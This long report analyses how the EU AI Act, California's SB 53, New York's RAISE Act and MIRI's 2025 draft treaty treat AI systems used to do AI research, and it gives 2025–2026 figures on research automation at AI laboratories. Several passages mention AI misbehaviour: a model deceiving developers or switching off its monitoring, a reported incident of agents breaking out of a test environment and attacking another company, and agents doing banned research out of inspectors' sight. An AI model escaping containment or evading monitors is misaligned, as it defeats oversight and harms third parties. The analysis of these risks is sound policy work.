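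Aguirre's method for counting computing power could include distant contributions without classifying each one. The method, described on the Keep the Future Human website, adds up all the computation in the "causal graph" of an AI system's output, meaning everything that went into producing it, including other neural networks and the computing power used to train them. If a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train writes the data for a new model whose own training takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer therefore could not stay under a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by moving part of the work into an earlier model.

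The method works best when the chain is short and well documented. Taken literally, it adds the same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the earlier model wrote the entire training set or a single example. If AI-written code also belongs in the causal graph, a laboratory that uses coding assistants throughout its software would have to include every assistant and the models that helped make them. A regulator could keep the totals manageable by ignoring contributions below a minimum size, but many small contributions would then go uncounted again.

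## What the laws of 2024–2026 leave out

No law in the European Union, California or New York limits how much of its AI research a developer may leave to AI systems. All three require large developers to assess some risks of the models they use internally and to report some information about them to officials. The scope of these duties depends on terms such as "deploy" and "placing on the market". These terms suit products that a company finishes before anyone uses them, but an AI laboratory can use an unreleased model for months to build the next one.

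### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models that many of them run on. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can do a wide range of tasks. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the European Commission designates, also counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties for models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

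Article 2 covers companies that place a system or model on the market or put a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". A laboratory that gives its Paris staff an in-house research agent therefore seems to have put a system into service. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, and Article 2 does not cover putting a model into service.

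*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a reading of the Act that would cover the models behind most internal research agents. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. Engineers make a model useful for research by giving it tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of a system.

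The argument is plausible, but a developer could contest it. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not answer it. A company could argue that no customer depends on its research agent. The Commission could reply that the successor model is a product and that the agent was essential to making it.

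The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give some support to the broad reading because their examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. If a laboratory uses an existing model to build a successor, Article 2(8) exempts its work on the successor. The existing model is already in use, so it would need to qualify under Article 2(6) to be exempt.

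Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research usually would not apply. A model that also drafts legal documents has more than one purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which has no such exemption. Because the Act defines neither kind, he borrows a test from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented if it develops a product or improves production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific. Making chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented, so AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's kernels would probably fall outside the exemption.

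The analogy is less helpful in other cases. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and its research is plainly scientific, but a model might discover a new learning method in a small, controlled experiment that the company then uses as the basis for its next commercial model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the research exemption for the system.

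The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Appendix 1.3 lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider when they decide which risks to analyse. But automated research is not one of the four risks they must always analyse (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation).

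*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires each signatory to describe, in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The signatory must also describe how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models". These requirements are the closest that any of these laws or codes comes to requiring a description of automated AI research.

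The Model Report is due by the time a signatory places the model on the market. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models on sale at least every six months, unless little has changed. Before a model reaches the market, they run lighter tests at points in development that they choose themselves. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

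### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm O'Melveny, companies must publish a transparency report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so companies don't have to publish this report for a model they use only internally.

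Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, companies must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased models and explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally".

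A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies submit the summaries confidentially, under a procedure described in the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

The law does not name automated AI research as a risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A company could find that its model doubles the speed of its research, conclude that no such incident is likely, and not have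 to report the acceleration as a risk in itself.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes several kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require actual harm. One exception is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A research agent that secretly switched off its monitoring might qualify, but one that followed instructions and produced a far more capable successor would not.

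New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law and also leaves the word "extensively" undefined. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. WXXI News and Mondaq reported in 2026 that registration would start that November and the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

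### Studies of internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. It examines whether each text covers a model used only inside the company, when the company must reassess the model, and what a regulator can learn about it, and it finds gaps in all three areas. Kwon and Casper did not study regulators' files or company records, so the paper shows what the wording allows but not how companies behave.

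The word "extensively" illustrates the gap in scope because it could refer to how long staff use a model, how many of them use it or how much the company relies on the results. Five researchers who direct thousands of agents could affect the model's successor far more than 5,000 employees who use the same model to draft emails.

The timing problem arises because companies change internal models without issuing the fixed versions that customers expect. A company might assess a model in January, train it further on the company's code every day in February and connect it to other agents by March. Kwon and Casper note that if the company considers each change immaterial, it may never have to reassess the model, even if the changes add up to a large gain in ability. The Code partly addresses this by listing new tools and more inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) as possible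 reasons to update a report, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

The third gap is that regulators know much less than developers. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can examine a released model, but only the people who work with an internal model can see it. Both states ask for summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test results, and neither state's law sets up a way to check the summaries. Officials may have the power to ask for more, but they must first know there is something to ask about.

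Kwon and Casper say that the AI Office mainly receives a company's general safety framework for internal models, because Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market. This claim is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of Pistillo's reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a Model Report is due for that model too. Whether the EU's information gap is large or fairly small therefore depends on a legal question that they describe as untested.

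In an earlier study, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about the wording of existing laws. They reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that most definitions of "deploy" were broad enough to include a company's internal use of AI. Colorado's AI law, for instance, defines the term simply as using a high-risk system.

Such coverage may do little about the risks of automated research. One of the study's examples is a Washington State bill on automated decisions, which might apply to a company that used AI to assign tasks to its research engineers. The company would then have to ensure that the system did not discriminate against any of them, but the bill would not regulate what they were building.

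Stix and colleagues also compared AI with other dangerous technologies. American laboratories need a government certificate to possess certain pathogens, and pesticide makers sometimes need a permit to test a new product before selling it. Neither the EU nor the two states require similar permission before a company uses a new model to help develop its successor. The researchers recommend that companies test a model for hidden, harmful aims before using it internally and share the results with selected government agencies.

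Pistillo co-wrote the 2025 review, and Kwon and Casper rely on his memo for their reading of the AI Act. The studies' agreement that the Act probably covers internal use is therefore weaker evidence than three independent analyses would be.

### Six months with an unreleased model

Suppose a large Californian developer with offices in New York and Paris has signed the Code. On 1 February 2027 it finishes training Model A with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Hundreds of researchers in all three places immediately start using A to write training code and run experiments for Model B. The company releases B on 1 August and never releases A.

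| Date | California | New York | EU, if internal use counts | EU, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 February | Framework covering internal use; review of A's risk assessment | The same, plus registration | Full risk assessment and Model Report on A | General safety framework only |
| February to July | Confidential summaries every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | New assessment if A changes materially; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Possibly incident reports |
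| 1 August | Public transparency report on B | Public transparency report on B | Model Report on B | Model Report on B |

In California, the company could propose sending summaries every six months, and if the state accepted this schedule as reasonable, the first one might arrive after B was finished. The public would see the company's general framework and the transparency report on B, but neither state would require a public report on A.

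In the EU, the AI Office could learn about A even on the narrow reading, because B's Model Report must describe how the company developed B. If the company already sold an older model, its regular update on that model would have to describe plans to develop it further with other AI systems. On the broad reading, the Commission might learn about A before training ended, because Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could avoid some of these disclosures by keeping A and everything A produced away from the Paris office, since the Act's provisions on internal use depend on a connection with the Union.

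None of these laws would require the company to wait for an official's approval before using A to build B. It could continue if it judged the risks acceptable, unless a regulator intervened.

### Whether disclosure is enough

There is a reasonable case for relying on disclosure. Lawmakers do not have to define automated AI research or decide how much of it is too much, and officials can learn how companies use their models before setting limits, which might otherwise be badly designed. Confidential reports also protect trade secrets better than public ones. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the workshop on automated AI research, considers the Code's safety chapter far stricter than current industry practice and expects it to improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

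A commentary in the National Law Review also favours leaving technical choices to companies but calls for more than disclosure. It suggests that each company name a senior person accountable for a highly autonomous system, and document human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. The proposal resembles the approval rule in the 2024 Beijing statement, and both leave open how much the person must understand before approving.

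Kwon and Casper argue that companies should follow the same safety and security requirements for internal models as for comparable models they sell. Even they do not call for an entirely new kind of regulation, and they accept that strict rules could burden ordinary research and that companies have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

Disclosure laws are limited because a company can report only what it knows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets had begun tracking the attack. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped before then, because the reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident.

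Some of the shortcomings are legal and fairly easy to fix. New York and California could define "extensively", and the EU could state in an article of the Act whether internal use places a model on the market. Legislation could also limit automated research, which these laws do not, but lawmakers would first have to decide they wanted a limit.

Even with better definitions, officials could not check a company's summary without test results, records of how staff used the model, and experts who could interpret them. California has no register of the developers it regulates. From 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the report will use anonymized, aggregated data and will not cover the normal use of internal models.

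Penalties matter only once someone has discovered a violation. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Employees may be the only people able to report a hidden violation, but SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to staff responsible for managing critical safety risks, so an engineer who noticed a problem while training a model might not qualify.

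Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does important work that the company relies on, whether or not the company calls it research. This would cover Model A from the start, but officials would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. They also discuss a threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model. Officials could measure this more easily, but a model that used billions of operations to answer routine questions might cross the threshold before one that used far fewer to design a better training method.

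## The 2025 draft treaty on computing limits and restricted research

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty much more detailed than the proposals of 2023 and 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress in general AI until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A conference version followed in July 2026 with the same limits but without the treaty text.

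The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft's rules limit computing power, chips and research instead.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The draft's articles on training and research have the same numbers as MIRI's, but some of their wording differs enough to change what would be legal.

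### Limits on training and chips

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans post-training (further training after a model's main training) above 10²³ FLOP. Only runs above 10²² FLOP require developers to report them in advance and get approval.

The upper limit is below the amount of computing used to train existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and his co-authors would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

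If a model predates the treaty, any further training of it counts as post-training, so the lower limit applies. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. States could not realistically stop people from running these models, but they could prevent large modifications.

The 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil had the same upper limit but counted only 32-bit operations. MIRI's text closes that loophole by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to infer a developer's purpose, whereas they must under the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

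For a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must give officials access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, then approve the run in writing. Officials can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies text is more lenient. It has no whitelist, and a run counts as approved if the supervising agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

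These limits work only if officials know where the chips are. States would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into a declared facility. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to check whether the results match. If they could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

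Scher and his co-authors calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate the chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for modifying an older model, in about ten weeks. A group could therefore break that limit on a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities, and officials would probably need an informant or an intelligence agency to discover it.

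### What counts as restricted research

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on computing power, as Miotti and Wasil recognised in 2023. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 in three years. A single invention, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), reduced the number by a factor of about seven. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, so that two years of progress took one, the number would fall by a factor of nine each year.

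The treaty's officials could lower the limits in response. But they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without monitoring, and the rules would eventually cover home computers. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft restricts research as well as computing power.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make it harder to check whether states are obeying the treaty. This includes better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" a model's abilities in the direction of superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to build such a model. It also includes training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, for example by spreading a run across many small sites, and methods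 designed to get around the computing limits. The article also restricts advances in manufacturing AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent banned research. They also could not support banned work in other countries by funding it, teaching it, publishing it or supplying "controlled tools or chips". The draft leaves the choice of which activities to ban until after the treaty takes effect.

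Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text is considerably broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that makes the models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, even if the gain is not significant. It also restricts all research on approaches to AI other than machine learning, and it has no general exemption for particular applications. Article II counts generating and selecting training data among the methods used to create frontier models but leaves out prompting, which does not change a model's parameters.

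Suppose someone finds a way of selecting training data that reduces the computing power needed for training by 2%. The website's wording would restrict this research, while MIRI's wording would probably allow it, because 2% is not a dramatic reduction. Thirty-five such savings in a row would halve the computing power needed (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), but MIRI's article doesn't instruct officials to count them together.

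### Who decides doubtful cases

The MIRI draft would create a Coalition Technical Body with a Research Controls division, to which every member state would send a representative. Researchers and governments could ask the division whether a project falls under Article VIII. The division could also change which restricted research is controlled and which is banned, or change the definition of restricted research. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions.

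An American laboratory might claim that its new training method is useful only for designing proteins, while Chinese officials suspect it would work just as well for language models. If the division decided to ban the method, the United States could veto the decision. The head of the technical body could impose an emergency restriction, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep it. Either power could therefore keep a method legal if the existing definition did not clearly cover it.

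The same problem affects challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The council must approve each one by consensus, so on a literal reading either power could block a visit to its own laboratories.

Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text instead sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The council decides most questions, including inspections, by majority vote. No single state could block a ruling, but the United States and China might be less willing to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote them.

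MIRI's text also seems to contain a drafting error. Under Article VIII, the technical body changes the research definitions through the procedure in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles open to ordinary changes. The website's list includes Article VIII.

### AI systems that do AI research

No article of the agreement mentions AI systems that do AI research. The subject comes up only in the introduction and the commentary, where Scher and his co-authors say they want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate that research. When they announced the draft, they cited the possible feedback loop as one reason nobody can foresee the point of no return.

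The articles nevertheless apply to some of this work. A successor model has to stay within the training limits whether a person or an AI designed it. Article VIII forbids banned research by "any entity" in a member state, so a company would break the rule by telling an AI agent to look for a much more efficient training method, just as it would by telling an employee to. This avoids a problem with ControlAI's wording, which made the same ten lines of code legal or illegal depending on who wrote them. Article VIII also covers some indirect uses of AI, such as designing a faster chip. The commentary suggests that officials could examine a new model's training data to see whether its developer was preparing it to automate AI research.

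Models that predate the treaty would stay in use. A company could keep selling an existing coding model or use it to search for new drugs. It could also use the model for AI research that Article VIII does not restrict, and for controlled research under supervision. The draft does not limit the total computing power a company uses to run a model, although officials may slow chips down if they cannot otherwise tell whether the chips are running a model or training one.

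The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so on a plain reading the limit does not cover the computing power an existing model uses to write training data for a new one. A company might use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have an existing model write data and then 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model on it, and only the second amount would count towards the limit. Aguirre's method would add the two together, along with the computing power used to train the existing model. Inspectors could refuse to approve the run or keep the technique off the whitelist, but no article requires them to.

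It is also unclear whether the draft restricts better ways of running an old model. Software that coordinates a hundred copies of a model might make them much better at research without any further training, but Article VIII's category on algorithms concerns training methods. Scher and his co-authors say in their commentary that the treaty must ban research that advances how models are run. The article's general phrase about advancing towards superintelligence might be broad enough to cover such research.

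They considered the question less urgent because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. They acknowledged that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive measures than the draft contains. By December 2026 this judgement of existing models was more than a year old. Any model finished before the treaty takes effect counts as existing, so the longer the treaty is delayed, the more capable the models that remain legal to use will be.

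### Checking a research ban

Article IX requires each state to have an agency that knows the researchers in sensitive fields, tells them what is forbidden and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text would also have officials monitor the researchers' whereabouts.

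This approach depends on there being few specialists. Scher and his co-authors counted 2,708 contributors named in publications on six recent models or model families. Because some leading companies publish no such lists, they estimate a total of about 5,000 across all of them, and they think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The scheme would be far harder to run if it had to cover everyone who could contribute, since some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

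The draft also relies on insiders and intelligence agencies to verify compliance. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from reporting violations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries.

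In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called the checks on research one of the plan's weak points. He described them as a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure they would work. He also said tracking specialists makes sense only while people are the main concern. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running models to develop AI, which he considered a much harder problem.

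Agents would weaken the checks on people. A secret project would need fewer staff, so fewer people could report it. Some of its staff might also not be on any official's list, because people with modest training might be able to direct agents that have the expertise they lack. An interviewer can ask a former OpenAI engineer what she worked on last month, but if she left hundreds of agents running, she may not know everything they tried.

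Inspectors would then need more evidence from the computers themselves. Agents need chips to run, and a data centre can record every request a model receives. But the most practical test in the draft only distinguishes training a model from running one. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange a lot of data, so slow connections between them can prevent it. An agent searching for a better training method and one repairing a bank's payment software can both work over slow connections, and they may look the same to an inspector who measures power and network traffic.

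The inspector could tell them apart by reading the requests, but those would include the bank's confidential code. AI companies already scan requests for signs that a user wants help with biological weapons. Scher and his co-authors do not know how thorough this scanning is, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, a May 2026 overview of the agreement, a facility must shut down if it cannot confirm that its chips are doing neither prohibited training nor prohibited research. If existing models could do banned research and inspectors could not tell when they were doing it, officials who applied this rule literally would have to turn off much of the world's AI. They would be under heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence instead.

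The whitelist would be more reliable than the interviews, because inspectors would check the method itself. If agents discovered a cheaper way to train a model, their owner could not openly use it in a run above 10²² FLOP without showing inspectors the code. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done banned research. Nobody would review the code for runs below that threshold, so agents could try thousands of ideas in them, and inspectors might learn of a discovery only when someone used it in a larger run.

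### Costs, vagueness and political will

Scher and his co-authors admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that AI improves through greater computing power and better methods, so stopping only one would let AI keep improving through the other. They hope that a fairly narrow ban would have negligible effects outside AI.

A country that let a professor teach a banned AI technique would be violating the treaty, and governments would set up secure systems for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. In the United States, such a ban might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

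Governments could also misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. Scher and his co-authors reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that will see the treaty as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

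Some AI companies object to a long halt because it would keep their models from getting better at alignment research, which they hope to automate. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Scher and his co-authors answer that early systems may not be able to solve this problem, while more capable ones may be unsafe themselves. The draft lets existing models work on alignment, but the boundary between alignment work and restricted research is not always clear. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable.

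The vagueness of Article VIII is harder to defend. The draft attaches no numbers to "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically". General abilities are also hard to separate from applications, since a model trained to write business software can also write code for training AI. Scher and his co-authors leave many details to later annexes and to the Research Controls division. They concede that even their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. In an online discussion of the draft, a reader suggested sharper tests, such as making researchers declare a specific task, or banning any system that still works well when other people copy it into a different field. A member of the team acknowledged that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

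A flexible definition is useful because officials can extend it to methods nobody has invented yet. But a disagreement about its meaning could have serious consequences, because Article XII lets states respond to violations, including violations of the research rules, with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. The state taking action would need credible evidence that the work was aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim only when someone breaks the training limits, so a disputed research project would not be enough evidence by itself. The two sides would probably still disagree about the aim of the project as well as the wording of the research rules.

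Scher and his co-authors accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with public commitments and limited information sharing. Later, the United States and China would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. MIRI adds that governments can change their minds suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

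That may be right, but a late change of mind would be a particular problem for this treaty. By the time a crisis persuaded governments to sign, existing models might already be able to do much of AI research. The limits on new training would still slow the next generation of models, but interviews with a few thousand specialists would reveal much less. The draft also lacks controls on running models, so negotiators would have to work them out during the crisis.

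## AI tools become routine in AI laboratories, 2025–2026

By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic estimated that its models led about a quarter of its AI research and development. People still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. Almost all the figures come from the companies, which count different things in different ways. They show AI doing a fast-growing share of the work, but no point at which ordinary assistance became self-improvement.

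### Shares of code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2026 the company put the share at 75%. Both figures cover all of Google, including work on products such as maps and email as well as the development of Gemini.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article from June 2026, reports that as of May 2026, Claude, the company's family of AI models, had written more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The measure counts only lines in production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically, so people may have written well under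 20%.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes short scripts and experimental code. Outsiders have questioned such claims. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that the share had reached 90% by 2025. The stricter measure is easier to defend but leaves out experimental code, where much AI research takes place.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure AI's share of research. Ten lines that change a training method can matter more than ten thousand lines for a billing page, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Still, Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations with staff at frontier developers, including at their July 2025 workshop, that heavy use of AI tools was real and widespread, so the companies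 are not simply inventing the trend to impress investors.

### Shares of research

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research more directly with an R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

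凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, workplace chat and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

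Work records are a better starting point than employees' guesses, but they can miss a conversation where two researchers decided what to ask the agent. The Claude judge might then credit Claude with the researchers' work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than it would distort the rise since February.

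The boundary between levels may also exaggerate the change. If an agent's share of a task rose from 45% to 55%, the task could move from "collaborates" to "leads", although the researcher's work had hardly changed. If many tasks crossed that boundary within a few months, the index would rise sharply even though the work had changed gradually.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent working time, for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than the staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

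The newest comparable figure for Anthropic comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in October. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Because this ratio covers Anthropic's employees generally, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation, comparing the two doesn't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much research. The ratio also doesn't measure how much agents accomplish, since an hour spent retrying a failed test counts the same as an hour designing an experiment.

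### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company uses the term for a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

Those measurements also show that, over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of these successful tasks alone, and a smaller share of all the tasks they attempted. They needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so the multi-day tasks in OpenAI's definition probably required at least as much steering as the four-to-eight-hour ones.

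Anthropic, by contrast, counts a coding session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. By this measure, again judged by Claude, the success rate on its most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If a researcher corrected an agent once and the agent then finished the job, OpenAI could record a success and Anthropic a failure. Negotiators would have to choose between these definitions before a treaty could limit the share of tasks that AI completes.

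### Experiments and whole projects

Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

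The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup to expect in real training. Engineers have usually optimised the code for large training runs already, which leaves less to gain. The test is good evidence that a model can run a long series of experiments once someone has chosen the goal and the scoring method.

Anthropic also tried giving agents a whole research project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters if people are to control systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%.

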